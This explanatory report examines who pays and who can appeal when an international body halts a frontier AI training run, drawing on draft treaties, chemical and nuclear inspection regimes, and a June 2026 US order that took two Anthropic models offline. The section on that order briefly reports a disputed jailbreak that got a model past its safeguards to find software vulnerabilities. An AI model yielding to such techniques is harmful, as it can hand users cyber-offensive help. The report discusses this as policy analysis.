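# Compensation, liability and appeal when an international body halts a frontier AI training run

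## What a halt order does, and what can be disputed about it

A halt order is a binding instruction to stop training an AI system until the body that issued it allows training to resume. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would give this power to an international organisation, the halting body. They respond to the worry that dangerous abilities may appear only when training is well under way, so approval at the start offers little protection. No halting body exists, so no court has ruled on an order from one. The nearest evidence comes from other fields where public authorities stop expensive private activity, such as nuclear power, deep-sea mining and merger control, and from a US order of June 2026 against two models from the AI company Anthropic.

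Every halt has a cost, even a justified one. If the law does not assign that cost, the developer bears it, because the developer's equipment sits idle. Whether someone else should bear it depends on exactly what was stopped, who ordered the halt, and what, if anything, was wrong with the order.

### Training runs, checkpoints and hold points

In a training run, a developer passes huge amounts of data through a model in small batches. After each batch, or step, software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The largest runs use tens of thousands of accelerators, which are specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. In most systems the chips are synchronised, so one broken chip stops all the others.

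Developers save checkpoints during training so that a sudden stop destroys only recent work. A checkpoint is a copy of everything the run needs in order to continue: the weights, the internal state of the software that adjusts them, and a marker of how far through the data the run has got. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps. A step takes about 20 seconds, so a sudden stop of the whole system destroys at most about 33 minutes of training. Frequent saving is worthwhile because Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. Before the system was redesigned, each restart took up to 10 minutes, and with failures this frequent the cluster was training only 44% of the time.

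The lost work costs little by industry standards. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, gives figures for Llama 3, an earlier Meta model trained on about 16,000 chips. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure meant repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of computation on average. Meta reported 419 failures during the run, and the repeated work cost as much as $15 million, or roughly $36,000 a failure.

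To the engineers, then, a halt order would be a very long version of an interruption they deal with many times a day. It might do less damage than a fault, since a developer with an hour's notice could save a fresh checkpoint and stop cleanly. The developer would usually lose only time. But an order to delete the checkpoints would destroy the work itself, and a long enough pause would leave the half-trained model out of date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and better algorithms would go on improving AI even under a cap on computing power. Because a checkpoint is also a working model of a sort, inspectors can test it during the pause, which gives both sides some evidence to use in a later dispute.

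A halt order differs from a hold point, which is a planned stage that training may not pass without approval. Nuclear licensing already uses hold points. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft safety guide, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2024), gives as examples the first pouring of concrete, the installation of major safety equipment and the start of commissioning. In July 2023, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) told the builder of Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in England, that it could not install the first reactor's pressure vessel, a steel container of almost 500 tonnes, without ONR's formal consent. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (February 2025) recommended giving that consent. The risks of lifting the vessel would probably not have justified a formal hold point by themselves, but ONR also wanted answers about quality shortfalls at one manufacturer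 and irregular records at another, and it wanted to publish the grounds for its confidence.

An AI hold point could fall after a fixed amount of computation, or between the main training and the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. The developer would know the date roughly in advance, could book other work for the chips, and would have to justify continuing. A halt order, by contrast, interrupts training that the authorities had allowed, or at least had not forbidden, at a time nobody had planned for. Most of the hard questions about compensation come from that difference.

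### Halting body, host state, developer

Treaties bind states, and an international organisation rarely has officers who could enter a data centre and stop a training run. In the usual design, therefore, the halting body decides, the state where the run takes place (the host state) turns that decision into an order under its own law, and the developer obeys the host state. The draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets a technical body order a pause and also obliges a state that discovers a run above the agreed limits to halt that run itself.

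An injured party could try to sue the halting body, the host state or the developer. The halting body assessed the danger, so it is the obvious defendant if the evidence was poor. However, it would probably have immunity, which means that national courts may not hear claims against an international organisation without its consent. The host state is easier to sue because its own courts can usually review what its officials do, but it would likely argue that the treaty left it no choice. The developer may be a defendant as well as a claimant. It may owe rent to a data-centre owner and a finished model to customers, and it would have to argue that the order excuses it from those obligations.

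Faults can also arise at different stages of the same case. The halting body might act on a false reading from a monitoring system. The host state might enforce a sound decision by cutting the power to a whole building when the order covered only one run. Or the halting body might lift the order, and the ministry might take three weeks to pass on the news. A rule that sends every claim to a single defendant would be simpler for the developer, but it would sometimes hold the wrong party liable.

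*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes alternative proposals that would work without an intermediary. States would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would be much faster, but the developer would then be in dispute with a foreign government. It may have no contract with that government and no investment treaty to rely on, and there might be no reasoned decision for a court to examine.

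### Correct, wrongful, mistaken and overlong halts

Two things decide what kind of halt it was: whether the order was lawful on the day, and what people learned later.

- A correct halt was lawful when made, and the danger was real.
- A wrongful halt was unlawful when made, for example because the developer had no hearing or the halting body had no adequate evidence.
- A mistaken halt was lawful when made, on evidence that justified it at the time, but later proved unnecessary.
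- An overlong halt was lawful at first and stayed in place after the reason for it had gone.

Real cases would not fit these labels so neatly. Suppose the halting body skips the hearing, and tests on the checkpoint then show that the model was dangerous. The halt was wrongful, but a proper procedure would have stopped the run anyway, perhaps a week later. The developer therefore lost about a week to the illegality, and a tribunal might award less than the value of that week.

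It is hard to prove that a halt was mistaken, because the feared harm would also be absent after a correct halt. Evidence that the halt was unnecessary has to come from tests on the saved checkpoint, from a similar model that someone trained without incident, or from the same run after it resumes. Some of that evidence may take months to appear. An error in the original measurement, such as a wrong reading from a faulty sensor or a miscount of the computing power in use, is much easier to show.

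When a developer claims that a halt lasted too long, the dispute is over when it should have ended. The developer will say that the order was no longer justified once its engineers delivered a fix, and the halting body will say that it needed time to check the fix. A tribunal would have a much firmer basis for judging the dispute if the treaty required the body to decide every two weeks or so whether to continue the halt, rather than letting the order run until the body was satisfied.

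### What a developer loses

Idle chips are the easiest loss to measure because accelerators have a rental market with published prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes of the rent for three common Nvidia chips, built from many cloud providers' quotes and surveys of contract prices. The exchange operator CME Group has also planned futures contracts on GPU rental prices. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, each contract would represent one month's rent for a single GPU, although the start depended on a regulatory review. A tribunal could use market prices to estimate the value of a month of lost use without relying on the developer's own figure.

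Staff costs can also be measured from the payroll. The parties can dispute how much of the payroll was wasted, since researchers whose run has stopped can usually analyse results or prepare the next one. Broken contracts are documented too. If a developer pays a fixed penalty for delivering a model late, the amount is in the contract. If a customer leaves, the developer has to show that the halt was the reason.

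Delayed revenue is harder to measure. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that during 2026 chip rents rose while the price of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge their users, plunged. Cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. Usage surged, but spending slowed sharply. A revenue forecast made that January would have been badly wrong by November even without a halt. A respondent could cite these figures to argue that the forecast was inflated, and the developer could cite them to argue that, in a falling market, the lost month would have been the model's most profitable.

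The parties can also dispute whether a halt loses revenue or only delays it. If a model will sell for a year whenever it is released, a 30-day halt delays that year of sales by 30 days and costs the developer little more than interest. If rivals will make the model obsolete on a fixed date, the developer loses 30 days of sales for good. The second case seems closer to the truth because AI moves so fast, but a tribunal would need evidence about products that did not yet exist.

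A lost lead over rivals is more speculative still. To value it, a developer would have to show that the run would have succeeded, how far its rivals got in the meantime, and what being first was worth. The size of the loss also depends on how widely the order applied. The 2025 draft agreement would let its technical body pause a whole class of training runs at once. If every serious competitor stops on the same day, no developer inside the agreement gains on another, though rivals outside it would remain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a treaty among the NATO countries and China, with the states outside having much less capability, though not a negligible amount. On that assumption, a developer would lose little of its lead in a general pause, but could lose a great deal of it if the order applied to that company alone.

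### A worked example: 100,000 chips idle for 30 days

If a cluster of 100,000 newest-generation accelerators stands idle for 30 days, or 720 hours, it loses 72 million GPU-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted rate of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. At the November 2026 rate, the loss is $392.4 million, or about $13 million a day.

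The sum rests on several assumptions. The developer pays the posted on-demand rate, with no discount for size or for a long contract. It lets none of the chips to anyone else, puts them to no other use, and saves nothing on electricity. The price holds steady for the month. If the developer owns the chips, the market rent stands in for the value of using them. The median also covers a mixed group, from Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip down to a consumer graphics card. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

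| Assumptions | Loss over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Newest chips at $5.45 an hour, all idle | $392.4 million |
| The same, with a 30% discount for a large contract (an illustrative figure) | $274.7 million |
| The same as the first row, with half the chips re-let at the full rate | $196.2 million |
| Chips released between 2020 and 2023, at Sarı's median of $1.60 an hour, all idle | $115.2 million |

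A halted developer could realistically rent out its idle chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some developers already do this with spare capacity, and a tribunal would probably expect a claimant to try. The income is less certain. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut of supply, so the $5.45 may already be too high. A pause on a whole class of runs would push rates down further, because many developers would be offering idle chips in the same week. If inspectors wanted the cluster left untouched as evidence, the developer could not rent it out at all.

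The work lost when a run stops costs little compared with these sums. With Meta's checkpoint interval, the worst case is 33 minutes of repeated training and a 10-minute restart. On 100,000 chips at the same price, this would cost about $0.4 million, a thousandth of the month's rent.

### The four questions

No halt order has ever reached a court, so it is useful to look at how other stoppages ended. They can be compared by who could challenge the order, whether it stayed in force during the challenge, how long a ruling took, and who bore the loss.

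Standing is the right to bring a challenge before a given court, tribunal or panel. The halting body addresses its decision to the host state, so a developer with strong reasons to sue may have no standing at the international level. The host state may have standing but no wish to contest the decision.

Some legal systems give an appeal suspensive effect, meaning the order does not apply while the appeal is pending. For a dangerous training run, this would defeat the order's purpose, since the run might finish before the judges had reviewed the case. Without suspensive effect, the developer in the example pays $13 million a day while it waits, even if it turns out to be right. Where suspension is not automatic, judges can sometimes still grant it after a quick first look at the case.

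The value of winning a challenge to a halt order depends on how soon the ruling comes. A developer that wins within ten days can resume its run, but after three years the model will have no commercial value, so the developer can at best get money.

A foreign developer may be able to seek compensation through investor-state arbitration, which a domestic developer cannot use. In these cases, a foreign investor claims damages from a state under an investment treaty, before arbitrators rather than the state's own courts. Claims often rely on two treaty standards. The first, indirect expropriation, covers measures that leave the owner in possession of the property but destroy most of its value. A 30-day pause fits that description badly, since the developer still has the chips and the checkpoint afterward, but a two-year pause might fit it rather well, at least for the half-trained model. The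 second, fair and equitable treatment, protects foreign investors from arbitrary, opaque or grossly unfair conduct by the state. A developer that had no hearing and received no reasons would more naturally start with this standard.

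## A draft treaty with a power to pause training, and the inspection treaties behind it

The most detailed text of a power to halt training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would commit the United States, China and as many other states as possible to keep training below fixed limits, perhaps for decades. MIRI offers the text as an example for negotiators and leaves several annexes unwritten, so a missing clause may be an oversight rather than a choice. Even so, the draft explains in great detail how to stop a run, and it gives the company that owns the run no part in what happens next.

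### How the pause would work

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires no permission for those below 10²². For runs in between, the host state must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either can refuse. Once training starts, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the halting body in this design, may monitor the run and demand checkpoints. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, "until it deems it safe" to go on.

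Under these limits, the CTB could pause only small runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, would reach 10²² operations in about a week. A run at the legal ceiling would therefore take 1,600 of them a week, or about 270,000 chip-hours. At the $1.60 an hour that Sarı gives for chips of that generation, the run would cost about $430,000. Real runs use chips less efficiently than this estimate assumes, so the true figure might be two or three times higher, but it would still be far less than the $392.4 million for a month of 100,000 idle chips.

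A training run on a cluster of that size would face a halt in one of two situations. The run might be illegal, in which case the developer would have little ground for complaint. Or the CTB might have granted an exception to the ceiling, which the draft allows for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Large claims over a pause would come from those exceptions, or from a looser treaty that kept the pause power and raised the limits.

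An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, oversees the CTB. The Council decides by consensus, but either member can veto a CTB decision. For an American developer, this veto is the closest thing to an appeal, because the White House, if persuaded, could end the pause the same day. A French developer would have to persuade the French government, which would then have to persuade the US or Chinese government.

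A veto requires no reasons or evidence, so it could let training continue on a dangerous model as easily as on a harmless one. It could also prolong a halt. If the CTB tested a checkpoint, found it safe and decided to let training resume, China could apparently veto that decision too, and the run would stay paused.

Under Article XI's dispute process, a state concerned about another state's conduct notifies that state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to clarify. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the first state may ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The council can have the CTB collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the offending state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

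This procedure suits an accusation that a state is hiding a data centre, but it is poorly suited to a complaint about a pause, because the two deadlines bind the accused state. The CTB is not a state, so it does not have to acknowledge or clarify anything. The council has no deadline.

### What a halted developer could not do

A developer has no standing under Article XI, because only a state can raise a concern. But the draft does let researchers and organisations ask a division of the CTB to clarify or change the boundary of forbidden research, and it gives whistleblowers protected channels and an offer of asylum. Since the draft already provides for private parties in these ways, a right for developers to ask for the end of a pause would be consistent with its design.

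A pause also has no time limit, although the MIRI researchers set one for a very similar power. In an emergency, the CTB's Director-General can lower the computation limits at once, without waiting for the council, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A pause order may rest on the same kind of urgent and incomplete evidence but never lapses, so a Director-General who wanted to stop a class of runs for a long time would have good reason to choose the pause.

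The draft creates no independent tribunal. The council can call for sanctions but has no express power to annul a pause or award money. If the CTB's evidence is in doubt, the council may ask the CTB to assemble the file. Because the council acts by consensus and the draft does not bar members from ruling on complaints against themselves, a complaint against the United States would succeed only if the United States agreed with it.

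The agreement has no clause on compensation. The commentary mentions paying chip owners only once, and not in connection with a pause. It notes that the US government could concentrate chips in monitored sites by taking private property for public use, provided it paid the owners as the Fifth Amendment requires. Executive Council members fund the coalition's regular budget, so the United States and China would have to pay an award against the CTB unless the treaty created a separate fund. That may be one reason to expect these two governments, whose consent matters most, to resist a compensation clause.

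### The version published with the book

A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The International Superintelligence Agency proposed in this draft looks more like an ordinary international organisation, with a conference of all member states above a 15-seat council.

| | November 2025 draft | Book version |
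|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first, by consensus | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, by majority |
| Start of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Approval by the agency, or 30 days of silence |
| Slow review | No deadline | Unlimited extensions on notice; states may appeal excessive delay |
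| Length of a pause | Until the technical body considers the run safe | The same |
| Can one state cancel a pause? | Yes, if it sits on the council | No |
| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |

The 30-day rule gives a developer a date to plan around, because training can begin if the agency has done nothing by then. But the agency can extend its review as often as it likes by giving notice, so the rule protects developers far better against a forgotten application than against a slow review. Here too, only a state can appeal against a delay, and the appeal goes to the agency's own head or to the council.

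Neither protection applies once training is under way. A developer may start a run if the agency does not respond, but a paused run stays stopped if the agency does nothing. The drafters could have applied the same rule to both, letting a paused run resume after 30 days unless the agency confirmed the order. However, an overworked or obstructed agency might then miss the deadline and let a dangerous run resume. *If Anyone Builds It* already accepts that risk for runs that have not started, though by the time of a pause there is at least some evidence of danger, which is a reason to be stricter.

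The wider council would protect developers from having their cases settled by the United States and China alone. A French company would also have its government on the council, because France has a permanent seat. But an American company would lose its quickest remedy, because its government would need eight of the 15 votes, if every member voted, instead of only its own veto as in the other draft.

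### The argument for speed and central control

The MIRI researchers have serious reasons for this design. Besides worrying that danger may show only in mid-run, they think a single failure anywhere could be irreversible, so they are willing to stop many harmless runs to avoid missing a dangerous one. A small council can react and amend the rules faster than a large one, and the vetoes provide some check on the technical body without slowing its first response.

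Article XII would allow states to take "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains the short deadlines in Article XI as an attempt to make the procedure fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before taking such action. If a rival state expected an appeal to last months while training continued, it might bomb the cluster, which would be much worse for the developer than a pause.

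This is a good argument against giving appeals suspensive effect, but a much weaker one for the other gaps. An order could take effect within the hour and still expire after 30 days unless the body renewed it. A tribunal could examine the evidence while the run is halted, and compensation would come later still. The willingness to stop harmless runs also makes compensation more pressing, because some halts will be mistaken. The researchers worry in their notes on amendments that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions if nobody reviewed them, so they propose review by the council.

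### Disputes in the other proposals

Other proposals leave even more open. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require every state to show that it can stop a training run before or immediately after the run crosses the legal limit, and to test its emergency plans regularly. States would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose, with no deadline and no named court. The treaty would require states to negotiate the creation of a halting body but would not create one itself, so at first every halt would be a national order and developers would have to rely on national law. Testing an emergency plan on a live run could also cause losses, and the treaty does not deal with those either.

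*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". If AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk unacceptable, states would have to make sure that development pauses. The recommendations include no procedure for disputes, no appeal and no compensation.

Scholefield and colleagues settle the burden of proof, which could decide most cases. AI safety institutes have to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so doubt counts against the developer. Yet Scholefield and colleagues also cite the UK's institute, which has said that present tests cannot certify a system as safe. A developer might therefore do everything right and still fail to prove its case. Few halts would be unlawful under this rule, because weak evidence of danger would be enough to justify them,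 and the main dispute would be over compensation for halts that were lawful but mistaken. The institutes would also have to recognise each other's results, so a British developer could lose a run because of a foreign institute's finding, which a British court might be reluctant to review.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to stop training without issuing an order. Each chip would carry a licence for a fixed amount of computation. When the licence ran out, the chip would shut down or slow severely until an authority renewed it. To halt a run, the authority would only have to refuse renewal. For a developer this could be worse than an order, because there might be no dated decision with reasons to challenge, and the authority could describe the stoppage as the ordinary end of a licence. A treaty with this mechanism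 would need to treat a refusal, or a failure to answer a renewal request in time, as a decision open to review.

The 2026 papers on withdrawal and enforcement mostly do not cover disputes. On when the limits should end, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year term and lets a state withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. It does not say what should happen if other states reject a withdrawal as illegitimate. In theory, a state could withdraw as a last resort against a halt it considers unjustified, but four months is a long time to leave a cluster idle. The MIRI draft is much harsher. It requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing state give up its large chip clusters, so withdrawing would not allow the run to resume.

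Drafters have put much more work into stopping AI than into what follows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names dispute resolution as part of any AI agreement but covers only technical enforcement, setting aside legal and commercial problems. Half of the eight proposals it compares include kill switches. National law has much the same imbalance. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none gives a complete account of when a stopped system may start again. The MIRI text, with its deadlines and its council, is one of the more developed on disputes.

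### What the Chemical Weapons Convention does about abuse

The MIRI researchers took most of Article XI from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance by inspecting chemical sites. The Convention gives states up to 10 days to answer a request for clarification. The researchers cut this to five because digital developments spread so quickly, and *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even five days may be too long. But they left out three of the Convention's safeguards for the accused.

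The first concerns challenge inspections, in which one state demands a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Blocking it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, and the two states involved cannot vote. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, so an undecided council cannot delay it.

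In the MIRI draft, by contrast, a challenge inspection needs the council's consent beforehand. This gives the United States and China firm protection from abusive requests, but also lets either of them block a justified one. Pause orders are subject to neither prior consent nor a 12-hour rule. A 12-hour rule would suit them quite well, because the halt could begin at once and the council, without the interested states, could cancel an obviously malicious order by the next morning. It would do little about honest errors, because few officials could find a faulty sensor or a miscounted run in half a day.

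Under the second safeguard, the OPCW's council considers after a challenge inspection whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether that state should bear any of the inspection's financial implications. A similar clause could be useful in an AI treaty that depends on national intelligence, as the MIRI draft does. The risk of having to pay might deter a government from giving the CTB false evidence to hurt a rival's leading company.

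However, the clause covers only abuse, not honest mistakes, and the council must consider a charge but need not impose one. The owner of the inspected plant gets no claim. How the council would use either power is also unknown, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

The third safeguard covers secrets. The Convention provides for a commission to settle confidentiality disputes when a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW. Such a body would matter even more for AI, because under the MIRI draft a developer must let the CTB see all its training code and data, and the CTB must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors may not carry data out of the building, and the CTB has a duty to protect commercial secrets, but seeing a new training method once might be enough for a competitor. A leak during a two-week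 pause could easily cost the developer more than the pause itself. The commission would be a limited model, though, because it handles only disputes between states and the organisation, and the Convention also provides that the OPCW is not liable when its staff break confidentiality.

### Damage claims and arbitration in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material from peaceful use to weapons, under agreements based on its model text, INFCIRC/153. The MIRI researchers quote the model's clause on protecting commercial secrets, but the clauses on damage, review and arbitration would have been just as useful to them.

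INFCIRC/153 allows a state and the IAEA to bring claims against each other for damage caused by the application of safeguards, other than damage from a nuclear accident, and requires them to settle those claims under international law. It does not define damage or specify how to calculate it. An unnecessary inspection that delayed the restart of a reactor might qualify, but the state would have to show that the IAEA had breached a duty, so the clause would help more with a wrongful halt than with a mistaken one.

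Under a separate clause, each side normally pays its own expenses. But if a specific request from the IAEA causes extraordinary expenses for the state, or for people and companies under its jurisdiction, the IAEA reimburses them, provided it agreed to do so beforehand. No one has to prove fault. An AI treaty could adapt this for costs that the halting body can foresee, such as the rental income a developer loses by keeping a cluster untouched for inspectors. The main weakness is the need for prior agreement, since a body trying to stop a run quickly is unlikely to agree to reimbursement first.

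A state that disagrees with the IAEA can ask for a discussion by its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, and take part in it. If the disagreement continues, either side can take it to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two choose the third. The draft agreement for AI has no similar procedure.

Two exceptions preserve the IAEA's freedom to act. The Board can require urgent action from a state even when a dispute is already under way, so arbitration does not delay it. The arbitrators also cannot review the Board's most serious judgment, a finding that the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons. An AI treaty with the same exceptions would let arbitrators decide whether inspectors damaged a cluster or kept it too long, but perhaps not whether the model was dangerous in the first place.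 The MIRI researchers could probably accept that, but a developer would get a hearing only on the less important part of its case.

### Why companies depend on their governments

Under both inspection systems, the claim belongs to the state. A company that loses money has to persuade its government to bring the claim, and the government can refuse. The government may agree with the inspectors, need their goodwill in another case, or have supplied the evidence itself. It can also settle for less than the company lost, and neither treaty obliges it to pass on what it receives. If the company sued the organisation directly, the suit would usually fail because the organisation has immunity.

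This arrangement is tolerable for inspections. A visit is expensive and disruptive, but it normally ends in days, and neither treaty lets inspectors close a lawful plant because it looks dangerous. Many nuclear operators were also state-owned when the IAEA drew up its model in the early 1970s, so the government often shared the operator's losses. Leading AI developers, by contrast, are mostly private companies. The MIRI draft applies a dispute procedure designed for inspections to a power that could stop part of their business for as long as the CTB sees fit.

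National law can make up for some of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as an example of how states bind private industry to a treaty. The same Act lets owners sue the United States when international inspectors take their property without compensation or commit a tort (a civil wrong such as negligent damage). An American chemical company can therefore bring a claim without the OPCW's consent or a diplomat's help, and the US government pays if the company wins. A company in another country has only the rights its own legislature gives it. The MIRI draft requires all states to pass laws that punish forbidden research, but it does not require them to give a remedy to a developer whose run the CTB stopped without good reason.

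## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for all customers worldwide. The order restricted the use of finished models but did not stop any training, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. It is still the closest real event to a halt order against an AI developer, because officials acted against a single company at very short notice and on disputed evidence.

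### From the letter to the withdrawal

Fable 5 is essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. Days after Fable 5's release, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, even a foreign employee of Anthropic in the United States. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans as well.

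That difference between the order and its effect would matter in a claim for damages. An American customer with only American staff lost access even though the licence rule did not cover it. The government could argue that this happened because Anthropic had no nationality check, and Anthropic could reply that nobody can build one in 90 minutes. The same dispute could arise over an order to halt one training run if the data centre could not stop that run alone.

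Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let "certain trusted partners", US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

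For two weeks, Anthropic's own foreign researchers could not access the models. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls on a model's weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. A halt order would need an exception for them from the first day, because a developer cannot show that a checkpoint is safe if its engineers cannot open it.

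### What each side said about the danger

Both sides accept that someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, but they disagree about how serious it was. Rozenshtein relays the government's case from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak, which gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

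In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

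Outsiders can test the claim about other models, but they have much less information for assessing the government's claim. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but didn't describe its findings. S&P Global (2026) also reports Kessler's view that the letter needed no review by other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, so more departments may review a single shipment than reviewed the order that took two models offline worldwide.

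The order ended without an official finding that a tribunal could use to decide whether it was a mistaken halt. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter described by DW, he said the controls ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. This outcome does not show who was right, because the government can present it as a danger reduced and Anthropic can present it as proof that a conversation would have been enough.

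### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this without a public rule or comment period. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), these letters usually cover sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters are confidential, but the press published Anthropic's four days after it arrived.

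Commerce cited its power under the Act to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited its power under the Export Administration Regulations to control exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

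It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software was generally not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that rivals copy models by distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of this. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

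Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government, despite having filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Rozenshtein found the export-control theory plausible and suggested that some dangerous outputs might themselves be controlled technology. However, Rozenshtein wrote before the letter was public, and the published text targeted the models rather than particular outputs.

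### What a court could review

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or poorly supported by evidence. But Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export control functions under the 2018 Act from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review, with two listed exceptions. A judge therefore could not cancel the letter just because they found the jailbreak evidence weak.

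A company can still argue that the order was ultra vires, meaning outside the powers Congress gave the agency, but it has to show a patent misreading of the statute, not just an arguable one. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, describes how FedEx made this argument and lost when it contested its liability for unknowingly carrying restricted goods. FedEx's claim might have done better under the APA's ordinary test.

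These cases are also slow. In July 2020, Commerce put a textile company in Xinjiang on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. A judge refused an injunction in November 2021. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that refusal in July 2022 in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, with the company still on the list. The court dealt only with the argument that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority (ultra vires), although the company had also claimed a denial of due process.

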